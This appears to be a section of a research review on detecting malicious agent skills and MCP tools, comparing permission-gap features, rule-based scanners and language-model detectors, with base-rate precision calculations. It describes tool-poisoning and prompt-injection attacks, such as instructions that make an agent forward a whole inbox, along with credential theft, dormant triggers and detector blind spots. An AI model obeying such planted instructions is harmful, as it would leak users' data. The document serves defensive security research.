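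Some of the hidden behaviour was serious. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to ask for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but submitted the order immediately. A third, described as repeating a message, also returned a secret key from the server's environment.

Shi and colleagues found signs that many mismatches came from developers' habits. 183 servers, 8% of the total, contained 60% of the inconsistent tools. In servers with several mismatches, two-thirds of them were of the server's most common type. Shared templates, shared documentation styles, or descriptions that developers forgot to update could produce this pattern. But the code alone does not show whether a particular developer meant to deceive.

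A tool can also be unsafe even if its description matches its code. In a tool poisoning attack, the attacker steers the model's behaviour by putting harmful instructions in the description.

### A more precise vocabulary for skills

Reviewers would get a more useful D from SkillGuard, the permission system for skills described earlier. Pan and colleagues divide its permissions into eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, execution, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own tools and policies. These groups cover 21 kinds of protected object, such as files, web pages and scheduled jobs. Each permission names an action on an object, as in `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB`, and has a protection level such as "normal" or "dangerous".

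An entry in the manifest can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's confirmation. It can also limit the action, for example to files in one folder. Unlike `allowed-tools`, the manifest can declare access to credentials and environment variables, so reviewers could compare declared and actual access to these too.

Because SkillGuard enforces the manifest, it would bring back the incentive that Android developers have: a skill with a missing permission might fail.

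Even careful skill authors would probably leave some permissions out, because they can't always predict which steps an agent will take. In the SkillGuard tests, two researchers independently wrote a manifest for each skill, and their choices agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. Yet when SkillGuard enforced the manifests, OpenAI's Codex CLI completed only 32 of 41 legitimate tasks, compared with 40 without enforcement. The other two coding agents completed as many tasks with enforcement as without it. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests lacked permissions that Codex needed for legitimate work.

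Other tests produced attacks with no permission gap. One added an instruction to an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to a particular address. The skill already had permission to send email, so there was no permission violation for SkillGuard to block. Another added an instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which required only the usual permissions to read and write files.

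Pan and colleagues recommend narrower permissions, such as lists of approved web domains. These might not stop the email attack, because the forwarded messages could go through the same mail service as legitimate ones. A list of approved recipients would be more useful against that attack. Neither list would protect the document, because the harm there comes from what the agent writes.

### Carelessness, exposure or malice?

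A gap is weaker evidence of malice when it is common among benign tools. The next table applies the previous section's upper limit, again using the shares among all the items examined.

| Gap | Items examined | Share with the gap | Odds of malice multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unused permission | 900 Android apps | 35.8% | 2.8 |
| Under-declaration | 770 skills with declarations | 59% | 1.7 |
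| Over-declaration | 770 skills with declarations | 39% | 2.5 |
| Any mismatch between description and code | 17,030 MCP tools | 11.2% | 8.9 |
| Undeclared side effect | 17,030 MCP tools | 2.8% | 36 |

Under-declaration can't double the odds that a skill is malicious. Undeclared side effects could be much stronger evidence, but only if they are common among malicious tools, which Shi and colleagues did not measure. Their category of undeclared side effects also includes fairly ordinary behaviour, such as leaving temporary files on the disk.

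Carelessness is the most likely explanation for a typical gap. The common Android errors came from confusion about permissions, and skill authors can leave a declaration incomplete without noticing any problem. A scanner that treated every mismatch as a sign of attack would therefore raise many false alarms.

The gap is better evidence of exposure on Android than in skills. An unused Android permission still gives the app access that an attacker could take over, so removing it makes the app safer. Correcting a skill's declaration may not reduce its access. If the author adds the shell to `allowed-tools`, the gap closes, but the skill can still do everything it could before, with fewer confirmation prompts. To judge exposure, a reviewer should look at what the skill can do and what the agent's session allows.

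A gap points more strongly to malice when the undeclared access contradicts the tool's stated purpose. If a tool is supposed to process files locally but sends them to an unknown server, someone should read the code. A document editor that reads files without declaring it is much less suspicious. Undeclared access can also point to an exploit on Android, where the system enforces declared permissions, but not in a skill, where declarations aren't enforced.

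A classifier for skills would therefore need separate features for each capability and each direction of the gap, instead of a single count of mismatches. If the 770 skills with declarations were suspicious or malicious at the same rate as the whole collection (5.4%), the classifier would have only about 42 such examples to learn from.

The gap may be more useful for correcting declarations before publication. Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or independent assessor write a capability profile from the skill's files and tie it to the exact version examined, but they have not built or tested such a system. With such a system, a marketplace could show the author any mismatch and ask them to explain it, correct the declaration or remove access that the skill does not need.

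## How well do static features detect malicious skills and tools?

Most static scanners for agent skills either miss more than half of the malicious skills or flag a large share of benign ones. Scanners that also use a language model usually find many more malicious skills with a similar number of false alarms. These results are only indirect evidence about Drebin's method, because nobody appears to have published a test of it on agent tools. The closest studies use scores with hand-set weights, classifiers trained on words, or existing commercial and community scanners.

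### A weighted sum of five signals

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds up weighted evidence from a skill's files, much as Drebin does for an app. But the program has only five inputs, and the researchers chose the weights themselves.

| Signal | What it looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Pattern density | Dangerous commands and keywords, relative to the length of the text | 0.15 |
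| Statistical anomaly | Unusual byte patterns, which may indicate encoded or encrypted content | 0.20 |
| Data flow | Sensitive data that the code reads, transforms and sends out | 0.30 |
| Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software libraries | 0.15 |
| Capability mismatch | Differences between what the skill declares and what its code does | 0.10 |

Each signal can reach 100 points before weighting. The program adds 5 points if two signals occur together and 10 if three or more do, not counting the statistical signal. It flags a skill at 25 points.

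A complete data-flow chain is worth 30 points, enough to trigger an alarm on its own. A capability mismatch, a form of the permission gap, is worth at most 10, which is not enough. Chen and colleagues gave it the lowest weight because declarations in benign skills were too inconsistent to be a reliable signal. This agrees with the earlier finding that most skill authors who fill in `allowed-tools` do it inaccurately.

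The researchers tested the program on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones. They made 199 of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into real skills and wrote the other 67 themselves. Its AUC was 0.93, which means a randomly chosen malicious skill had a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

In five-fold cross-validation, F1 was 73.4%, with a precision of 89.4% and a recall of 62.2%. In a single run at the 25-point threshold, recall was almost the same but precision was only 63.4%, which lowered F1 to 62.9%. A different threshold is unlikely to explain the gap in precision, because raising it enough to remove most of the false alarms would normally reduce recall too. The single run better reflects how the program performs as described. Its figures imply about 96 false alarms, or 4.8% of the benign skills.

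Detection depended heavily on the type of attack:

| Attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sending data to an attacker | 28 | 93% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 29 | 83% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 45% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Remote script | 29 | 28% |
| Destroying files on the host | 11 | 0% |

The destructive skills used standard functions such as `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a folder and its contents. They sent nothing over the network, imported no unusual libraries and contained no encoded data, so they triggered none of the five signals. Adding a rule for deletion commands would flag many harmless skills, because ordinary cleanup scripts use the same functions. With only 11 samples, the true detection rate could be somewhat above zero, but the reason for the failure is clear. The prompt injections that the program detected contained blocks of code, while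 those written purely in prose had no features it could measure.

Chen and colleagues also scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414 (1.75%). They read the highest-scoring ones and found that most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and kits for authorised penetration testing, which need the same dangerous-looking commands as an attack.

### Classifiers trained on words

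*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) learns its weights from examples, as Drebin does, but uses the words of MCP tool descriptions as features. The malicious examples were 485 descriptions from MCPTox, the benchmark of poisoned descriptions mentioned earlier, and the benign ones came from public code by well-known developers. The classifiers were a linear support vector machine and two neural networks: BERT, a pretrained language model trained further for this task, and a BiLSTM, which processes a text in both directions.

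All three correctly classified all 142 held-out descriptions, 48 of which were malicious. On the same descriptions, a set of hand-written text patterns from Cisco's MCP scanner found 10 of the 48 malicious ones and wrongly flagged six of the 94 benign ones.

The perfect scores are probably due largely to the data. All the malicious descriptions came from one benchmark and all the benign ones from elsewhere, so a classifier could succeed by learning the benchmark's style. BERT associated words such as "must" and "should" with malicious descriptions, while "delete" and "execute" were not among its most influential words. Commanding language may be a real clue, since a poisoned description has to tell the model what to do, but this test can't show whether that clue would work on descriptions from other attackers. The classifiers also don't examine a tool's code, so a harmful program with an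 ordinary description would pass.

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a change of source affects detection. They combined 13 public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills, then trained a linear SVM on the words in each skill. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign skills.

| How they split the data | Macro-F1 |
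|---|---:|
| At random | 0.932 |
| Similar malicious skills kept on the same side | 0.916 |
| Whole sources held out for testing | 0.665 |

On sources it had not seen, the SVM still found 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. The makeup of the sources is a more likely cause of the decline than near-copies, since separating the near-copies barely changed the result. Six of the 11 sources of malicious skills contained no usable benign ones, and a classifier trained on such data can learn which collection a skill came from and treat anything unfamiliar as malicious.

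Classifiers can't use this shortcut when all the skills come from one marketplace. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) trained 12 kinds of classifier on 11,010 skills from ClawHub, half of which the marketplace had labelled suspicious. The inputs included descriptions, documentation, code and file paths. The best classifier, a logistic regression, was right 72.6% of the time and a linear SVM 68.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are limited evidence of how well the classifiers detect malicious skills, because the labels came from automated scanners that often disagreed with each other. The paper suggests adding more specific features, such as whether a skill needs administrator rights or reads sensitive data.

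### The missing test

Those suggested features are close to Drebin's, but no published study appears to have trained a linear model on the permissions and API calls of skills or MCP servers. The program in *SkillSieve* (2026) uses similar inputs, counting system, network and environment-variable operations in a skill's code and checking the frontmatter for requests for sensitive variables. But its learned component is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and it works alongside several language models. SkillsMetric and the MCP scoring program by Huang and colleagues use simple sums, but people set the weights.

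*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested two models built to find malicious packages in public code libraries, without retraining them on skills. MalGuard's neural network flagged only four of 4,000 benign skills but found just 15.1% of the malicious ones. SAP's decision tree found 99.5% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,858 of the 4,000 benign ones. These results show that the models do not transfer to skills as trained, but not whether the same features would work after retraining, as Drebin's did on newer Android apps.

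MalSkillBench contains the skills' scripts as well as their instructions, so the data for a direct test already exists. Researchers could train Drebin's SVM on this data, once with features for the permission gap and once without, and hold out whole sources as Wang and colleagues did.

### How rule-based scanners perform

MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Guo and colleagues collected 703 of the malicious skills from the wild and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 with a language model that inserted known types of attack into real skills. They kept a generated skill only if running it in a sandbox produced evidence of the intended attack. The benign skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub and had passed its security screening.

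The next table compares scanners that use only rules with scanners that also use a language model. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 21.5% | 0.133 |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 6.1% | 0.240 |
| Panguard | Rules | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.299 |
| Sentry | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% | 0.402 |
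| Cisco skill-scanner | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% | 0.490 |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% | 0.676 |
| Cisco skill-scanner | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.807 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.856 |
| Sentry | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.886 |

Skill Security Scan was more likely to flag a benign skill than a malicious one. The best F1 among the rule-based scanners was 0.676, only slightly above the 0.66 that a program would score by flagging every skill in this collection. Flagging everything would score that high because about half the skills are malicious and none of them would be missed.

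Results on real attacks alone can overstate how well a detector works. VirusTotal, the service that supplied Drebin's labels, detected 21.6% of all malicious skills but 87.9% of those found in the wild. Two accounts had published 81% of the wild skills, and most used the same trick of asking the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite that contained malware. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware like this, but it caught only three of the 33 wild skills that stole credentials in other ways.

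Detection rates also depend on the scanner's threshold. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), Cisco's rule-based scanner found only 10 of 65 malicious skills, with no false alarms on 13 benign ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) counted a skill as malicious if the same scanner raised even one alert. With that threshold, the scanner found 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones.

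Counting alerts is also an unreliable way to rank skills. Truong-Le and colleagues ran a large set of general malware rules on the same 140 skills. The rules produced an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and only 60 per malicious one.

There is less evidence on MCP servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested scanners on 120 generated malicious servers covering 12 types of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. A scanner that used language models to read the configuration files and source code did well on several of the other types.

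### Six detectors on the same skills

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) went beyond these comparisons by examining why each detector made its mistakes. The question matters in practice because NVIDIA's skillspector recommended against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 ClawHub skills for which the researchers obtained its results.

The study covers six detectors with public source code. Marketplaces already use four of them, and the other two are community projects that did well in earlier benchmarks. Two of the six can run with or without a language model, which allows a direct comparison. The researchers ran every mode that needs a language model separately with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

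The test set contains 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Yang and colleagues checked the labels by hand in the two datasets collected in the wild, and confirmed only 95 of 157 skills labeled malicious in one and 148 of 193 in the other. They then left out skills that were merely risky or whose intent was unclear, so the test is easier than classifying skills in a real marketplace. MalSkillBench supplied about a third of the malicious skills, so the test set also isn't fully independent of it.

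The table shows each detector's result in rule-only mode, if it has one, and its best result with a language model. Times and costs are averages per skill, and the researchers estimated the costs from commercial model prices.

| Detector | Language model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ClawHub-Mod | None | 7.4% | 0% | 0.139 | 0.05 | – |
| Cisco skill-scanner | None | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.501 | 4.0 | – |
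| skillspector | None | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.636 | 1.0 | – |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 | 25.0 | – |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.898 | 109.5 | $0.553 |
| skillspector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.902 | 20.5 | $0.162 |
| Cisco skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.919 | 69.3 | $0.0004 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.943 | 77.8 | $0.0012 |

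Across all the combinations, F1 ranged from 0.139 to 0.771 for rules alone and from 0.793 to 0.943 with a language model. Flagging every skill in this test would score 0.75, so F1 can be high despite many false positives. Using rules alone, skillscan-security reached 0.771 by flagging half the benign skills, while skillspector with Qwen3.6 scored 0.793 and flagged only 7.0% of them.

The rules in skillspector found 52.0% of the malicious skills while flagging 17.3% of the benign ones. Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 found 95.1% of the malicious skills at almost the same false-positive rate.

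More expensive models did not reliably give better results. The most accurate detector, skill-vetter, cost about a tenth of a cent per skill with Qwen3.6 and 51 cents with GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.4 raised recall by less than two percentage points but raised the false-positive rate from 6.3% to 30.8%. Checking all 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues found on ClawHub would cost about $99 with Qwen3.6 and $43,000 with GPT-5.4.

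### Why harmless skills set off alarms

Yang and colleagues examined up to three of the reasons, or findings, that a detector reported for each false alarm. They sorted 2,790 findings by cause.

The most common cause, at 36%, was access to credentials or local files and settings. Nearly half of these findings involved normal use of an online service. For example, a skill called clawcall makes phone calls on the user's behalf. One detector blocked it for sending its API key to ClawCall, the company that had issued the key. Another 39% of the findings in this group involved ordinary local work, such as reading a configuration file. In the rest, the detector misclassified a description or placeholder as actual access.

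Code that might be open to attack accounted for 19% of all findings. Detectors flagged shell commands, network requests and database queries without checking whether an attacker could influence them. In 54% of these cases the inputs were local, such as the user's own arguments, and in 45% the detector misidentified harmless code or text. The remaining 1% involved a possible vulnerability, which does not show that the author meant harm.

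A further 12% of findings, or 345, concerned a mismatch between a skill's declared scope and its behaviour. This is the closest real-world test of the permission gap as a warning sign:

- In 43% of these cases, the mismatch was real. The author had exaggerated what the skill could do, for instance, or requested more access than it needed.
- In 18%, the skill simply had no permission declaration.
- In 39%, the mismatch did not exist or the detector had too little evidence for it. Cisco's scanner reported undeclared use of the Bash shell in a skill that declared `Bash(python3:*)`, because its rule accepted only an exact match with the tool's name.

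These figures cover only false alarms, so they don't show how often a mismatch correctly identifies an attack. One rule in skillscan-security, which reports undeclared network access, allows a rough estimate. It flagged 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by only about 1.6.

Credential access is a misleading signal for a similar reason. A skill that connects to an email account has to read a password or token and use the network, and so does a skill that steals the token. As with Drebin and text messages, the features do not show whether the skill's purpose justifies the access.

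### What a language model adds

A language model can compare a skill's stated purpose with its commands and code. The instructions in skill-vetter tell a coding agent to read every file, check for a list of warning signs and judge whether the requested access fits the task. The agent can then accept a token that an email skill needs but flag the same token in a text formatter. It can also detect harmful instructions written in plain language, which rules for code largely miss.

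Language models can still make the same mistakes as rules. Credential and local-state access was also the largest cause of false alarms for skill-vetter. Yang and colleagues added instructions telling it to consider legitimate uses and not to dismiss a real attack because, for example, the skill contained no executable code. On new skills from MalSkillBench, false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 66 to 9 out of 150, and F1 rose from 0.784 to 0.950. F1 improved in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the exception being Qwen3.6 on a dataset that the researchers had not used to develop the instructions.

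A detector's errors also depend on how it combines rules with a model. In Cisco's scanner, the model can add findings but cannot remove those from the rules, so adding it can only increase the number of false alarms. In skillspector, a model reviews all the findings and discards those it cannot confirm. With Qwen3.6, this reduced the false-positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0%, but the model also discarded some correct findings.

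The two kinds of detector miss attacks for different reasons. When rule-only modes missed an attack, they usually had not detected the harmful part of the skill. In about three-quarters of the misses with a language model, the detector found something harmful but rated it as minor or dismissed it. In 92 cases, skill-vetter identified malicious instructions but let the skill through because its files contained no code to carry them out. The instructions could still have led a user or agent to run a program from somewhere else.

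Language models also do not always give the same answer twice. Yang and colleagues ran each detector three times with Qwen3.6 on their most difficult wild dataset. The verdict changed between runs for 33.3% of the skills with skill-vetter and for 64.3% with AI-Infra-Guard, although their overall F1 varied much less. A marketplace that scans each skill once could therefore approve one that it would have blocked on another run.

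Adding a small model may not help. When Truong-Le and colleagues added Qwen3:8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to Cisco's scanner, the scanner found five fewer malicious skills and raised seven more false alarms than it did with rules alone. Their own system did better. It gives larger models the skill's text, static findings and a record of what happened when an agent tried the skill in a sandbox. The table shows how the evidence affected this system's results on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

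| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skill's text and code only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| With static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| With sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| With both | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Static findings alone made the system much more cautious, but combined with the sandbox record they helped it find five more malicious skills without adding false alarms. Most of the improvement came from observing the skill in use, which a static classifier cannot do.

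Static features may still find things that a language model overlooks. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills with Claude Opus 4.6 in a sandbox and checked whether the model's output mentioned the threat. When harmful data was hidden inside other content, the model mentioned it for 56% of skills, while the static program detected 93%. The model did better on skills that ran a hidden binary program, with 84% against 42%.

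Chen and colleagues therefore propose running fast static analysis on every skill and sending only the suspicious ones, about 2%, to a language model. But the language model never receives the attacks that static analysis misses. If static analysis finds 62% of malicious skills, as SkillsMetric did, the combined system cannot find more than 62%. A language model costs about a tenth of a cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run one on every submission and use the static findings as additional evidence.

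## How many of the alarms would be false?

Most alarms about agent skills would be false at the malware rates measured so far, even with the best detector researchers have tested. Benign skills outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones. The ratio of false to true alarms depends on the share of skills that are malicious, and published estimates of that share differ by a factor of more than 50.

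### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Out of N items, bN are malicious and (1 − b)N are benign. The detector flags r · bN of the malicious items and f · (1 − b)N of the benign ones. N cancels out, which leaves:

precision = r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability from new evidence. In the original test by Arp and colleagues, r was 0.94, f was 0.01 and b was 0.043. Precision is therefore 0.0404 / (0.0404 + 0.0096), or 81%, as calculated earlier.

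Now suppose only one app in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 apps, Drebin would flag 94 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. Only 94 of the 1,093 alarms, about 9%, would be correct, although the classifier is the same.

An alarm multiplies the odds that an app is malicious by r/f, which is 94 for Drebin. A Drebin alarm is therefore more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about one app in 95 is malicious.

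### How common are harmful Android apps?

Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) reports that potentially harmful applications made up 0.04% of installations from Google Play in 2018 and 0.92% of installations from other sources. Google found at least one such app on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play and on 0.68% of those that also installed apps from outside it.

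| Setting | Base rate | Drebin alarms that would be correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drebin's original collection | 4.3% | 81% |
| Installations from outside Google Play, 2018 | 0.92% | 47% |
| One app in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Installations from Google Play, 2018 | 0.04% | 4% |

The two Google rows are rough because Drebin's error rates are per app, while Google counts an app each time someone installs it. In Google's figures, a harmful app with a million installations counts a million times.

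The rate also depends on what Google counts as harmful. More than half of the harmful installations from Google Play in 2018 were click-fraud apps, which secretly simulate clicks on advertisements. Without them, the rate would have been 0.017%. Google added click fraud to its definition in 2018 and stopped counting it from January 2019. The 2018 rates also leave out apps that weaken a phone's security at the user's request, such as tools for taking full control of the device. Those made up another 0.11% of installations from outside Google Play.

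Newer figures are less useful for this calculation. During 2020, Google dropped apps from outside Google Play from its public charts, and its *Android ecosystem security* page now charts the share of devices that have a harmful app from Google Play, over a rolling 12 months. Google reports that in 2025 it found more than 27 million new malicious apps outside Google Play and kept 1.75 million policy-violating apps from being published in the store. Neither count comes with the total number of apps examined, so we can't calculate a base rate from them.

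The second count shows that the base rate depends on where a detector is used. The 0.04% describes what people installed after Google had screened the store. The share of bad apps among new submissions is presumably much higher, so the same classifier would have better precision when screening submissions than on a user's phone.

### 157 malicious skills among 98,380

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest searches for malicious agent skills. In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp, two registries that index public GitHub repositories without vetting them. They called a skill malicious if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials or manipulating the agent, and its implementation suggested that the harm was intentional.

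| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of the collection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Behaved suspiciously in a sandbox | 762 | 0.77% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two people | 157 | 0.16% |

The first filter, a static scan, searched each skill for 14 patterns, such as reading secret keys from the environment or downloading a script and running it. A language model also checked the instructions for hidden or manipulative directions.

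The researchers then ran each of the 4,287 candidate skills in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys. They invoked each skill several times with different inputs, within a 60-second limit. They sent a skill on to human review for behavior such as sending the fake keys to an outside server or contacting a domain its documentation didn't mention.

Finally, two researchers independently read the logs and code of the remaining 762 skills. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 they rejected were benign tools with security functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

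Liu and colleagues call the result a lower bound because both filters can miss attacks. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern never entered the sandbox as candidates. If 1% of them were malicious, that would add 941 malicious skills, six times the number confirmed, and raise the base rate to 1.1%.

The sandbox also misses skills that wait for a certain date, a particular kind of computer or a later session. To estimate how many, the researchers examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They classified 1.9% as attacks that needed more than one session, which suggests about 78 more malicious skills among all 4,130. They classified another 93.2% as having dormant triggers, which are conditions that the 60-second test did not set off.

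If every skill in that category were malicious, the total would rise to about 4,100, or 4.2% of the collection. That is probably far too high, because the researchers never saw those triggers cause harm, and the category is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the 605 skills rejected after human review were benign.

The count of 157 malicious skills may also be too high. When Yang and colleagues rechecked them, they confirmed 95 as malicious and judged 34 benign. They considered the other 28 risky but without malicious intent, or could not determine the intent. Counting only the 95 gives a base rate of 0.10%. Liu and colleagues treat the registries' removal of all 157 after receiving their reports as independent confirmation. But a registry might also remove a skill that is dangerous without being malicious.

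### Why other estimates are near 5%

Pandey and colleagues used a scanner that rated 5.4% of skills suspicious or malicious, more than 30 times the 0.16% above. They also cite an earlier study of 31,132 skills that found likely malicious intent in about one in 20. They say that the two methods have little in common, and that the similar results are weak evidence, but the only outside check available.

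| Estimate | Skills examined | Skills counted | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues, as relabelled by Yang and colleagues | 98,380 | 95 | 0.10% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | About 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% |
| The same study, including offensive security tools | About 134,000 | 211 | 0.16% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Pandey and colleagues, malicious only | 6,309 | 206 | 3.3% |
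| Pandey and colleagues, malicious or suspicious | 6,309 | 338 | 5.4% |

The gap appears even within a single marketplace. On skillsmp, Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193 (0.19%), while Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 260 of 3,947 (6.6%). The second study took place about half a year later and sampled skills by popularity, leaving out the most popular and the unused ones, so the populations differ somewhat. But the 35-fold difference probably has more to do with what the researchers counted.

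The low estimates count skills that people confirmed as malicious, whereas the 5.4% counts skills that a scanner flagged. A scanner with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 5% of a collection with no malware. Pandey and colleagues had people read a sample of the skills their scanner passed, but had not finished reviewing those it flagged, and they give no precision figure. The true rate in their collection could therefore be well below 5.4%.

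Dual-use tools account for another part of the difference. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat in this study were offensive security tools, which can serve either to test a system's security or to attack it. Without them, the rate would be about 3.6%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* treats such tools separately unless they attack the user or the agent. Including them raises its count from 131 to 211.

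Copies can also change the result. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, using one template to impersonate 85 different brands. Counting that campaign once would leave 73 cases. Yang and colleagues removed exact copies from another collection, which reduced its malicious skills from 703 to 193. The same check removed none of the 157, presumably because the brand names made each copy slightly different. Copies should be grouped when counting separate attacks, but a base rate for alarms should include them all because a user browsing a marketplace can encounter every one.

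Any of these estimates may already be out of date. Yang and colleagues report that skillsmp now indexes more than four million skill files, compared with the 73,193 skills collected in January. Nobody knows whether malicious skills have increased at the same pace.

### The best detector at both ends of the range

The most accurate detector in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6, flagged 93.0% of the malicious skills and 6.3% of the harmless ones. In that test, 95.7% of its alarms were correct, largely because 60% of the test skills were malicious. The next table applies the same error rates to 100,000 skills.

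| | Base rate 0.16% | Base rate 5.4% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 5,400 |
| Correct alarms | 149 | 5,022 |
| False alarms | 6,290 | 5,960 |
| Precision | 2% | 46% |

At the low end, a reviewer would have to read about 43 flagged skills to find one malicious skill. At the high end, about half the alarms would be correct. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the skills are benign in both cases.

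An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by about 15. Most of its alarms would be correct only if more than 6.3% of skills were malicious, which is higher than every estimate in the previous table. At a base rate of 0.16%, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.15% for half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall. That is about 1/40 of the measured rate.

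These calculations assume that the test's error rates also hold in a marketplace, and there is reason to doubt that. On ClawHub, skillspector advises against installing 45.8% of skills. In the test by Yang and colleagues, its highest false-positive rate was 22.2%, with a recall of 94.2%. At those rates, it would flag only about 26% of all skills on ClawHub, even if 5.4% were malicious. ClawHub may configure the scanner differently, but real marketplaces also contain the ambiguous skills that the researchers left out of their test.

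We can calculate the maximum precision of these recommendations without knowing the scanner's recall. If 5.4% of the skills are malicious and skillspector flags every one, they would make up 12% of the skills it advises against. If only 0.16% are malicious, that share would fall to about one in 290.

Users learn little from a warning that appears on almost half of the skills. Milder warnings are even less informative, because skillspector reported at least one finding of low severity or above for 91.4% of the skills, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard did so for 55.2%.

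### When correct flags are too common

Over-privilege causes the opposite problem. A detector for it could have high precision and still not help a reviewer much, because it would correctly flag so many tools.

Suppose half of all skills were over-privileged and a detector had the same 93.0% recall and 6.3% false-positive rate. About 94% of its flags would be correct, but it would flag about half the marketplace, and a reviewer would still have to read all the flagged skills.

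The real share of over-privileged skills is uncertain because measuring it requires judging what each skill needs. Pandey and colleagues found at least one elevated capability, such as shell or network access, in 70% of skills. By their broader test of exposure, 49% carried some risk. In a narrower category, 776 of the 6,309 skills (12%) expanded the agent's authority beyond the task. If that share held across the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues found on ClawHub, a perfect detector would flag about 10,500.

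A correct flag for exposure is also weak evidence of malice. All 338 suspicious or malicious skills in the study by Pandey and colleagues were among the 3,089 that carried risk. Knowing that a skill carries risk raises the probability of a suspicious or malicious verdict only from 5.4% to 11%.

Marketplaces have to remove malicious skills, but they can let honest authors narrow the access of over-privileged ones. Google takes this approach with apps, and says that in 2025 it prevented more than 255,000 of them from getting excessive access to sensitive data. Automatic feedback to authors can cover thousands of skills because it doesn't require a security expert to read each one.

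To find the cases that need an expert, a marketplace can look for rarer combinations, such as credential access with network access. Pandey and colleagues also found 628 skills, 10% of their collection, that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who plants instructions in the untrusted content could use this combination to steal the data, even if the skill's author is honest.

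### From installations to tool calls

A company may also want to check what its agents do after installation. It would then have far more items to examine, because an agent can call the same tool hundreds of times a day.

A hypothetical company has 500 agents. Each day, they install 50 new skills in total and make 100,000 tool calls, or 200 per agent. Ten of those calls are harmful. The table shows how many false alarms the company would get each day at three false-positive rates.

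| False-positive rate | False alarms from 50 installations | False alarms from 100,000 calls |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6.3% | 3 | 6,299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 10 |

One person could investigate three alarms a day, but nobody could properly investigate 6,299 false alarms. With a recall of 93%, there would be only about nine correct alarms in addition to these. At Drebin's false-positive rate of 1%, about 99% of the alarms would still be false. The company would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% for about half of the alarms to be correct.

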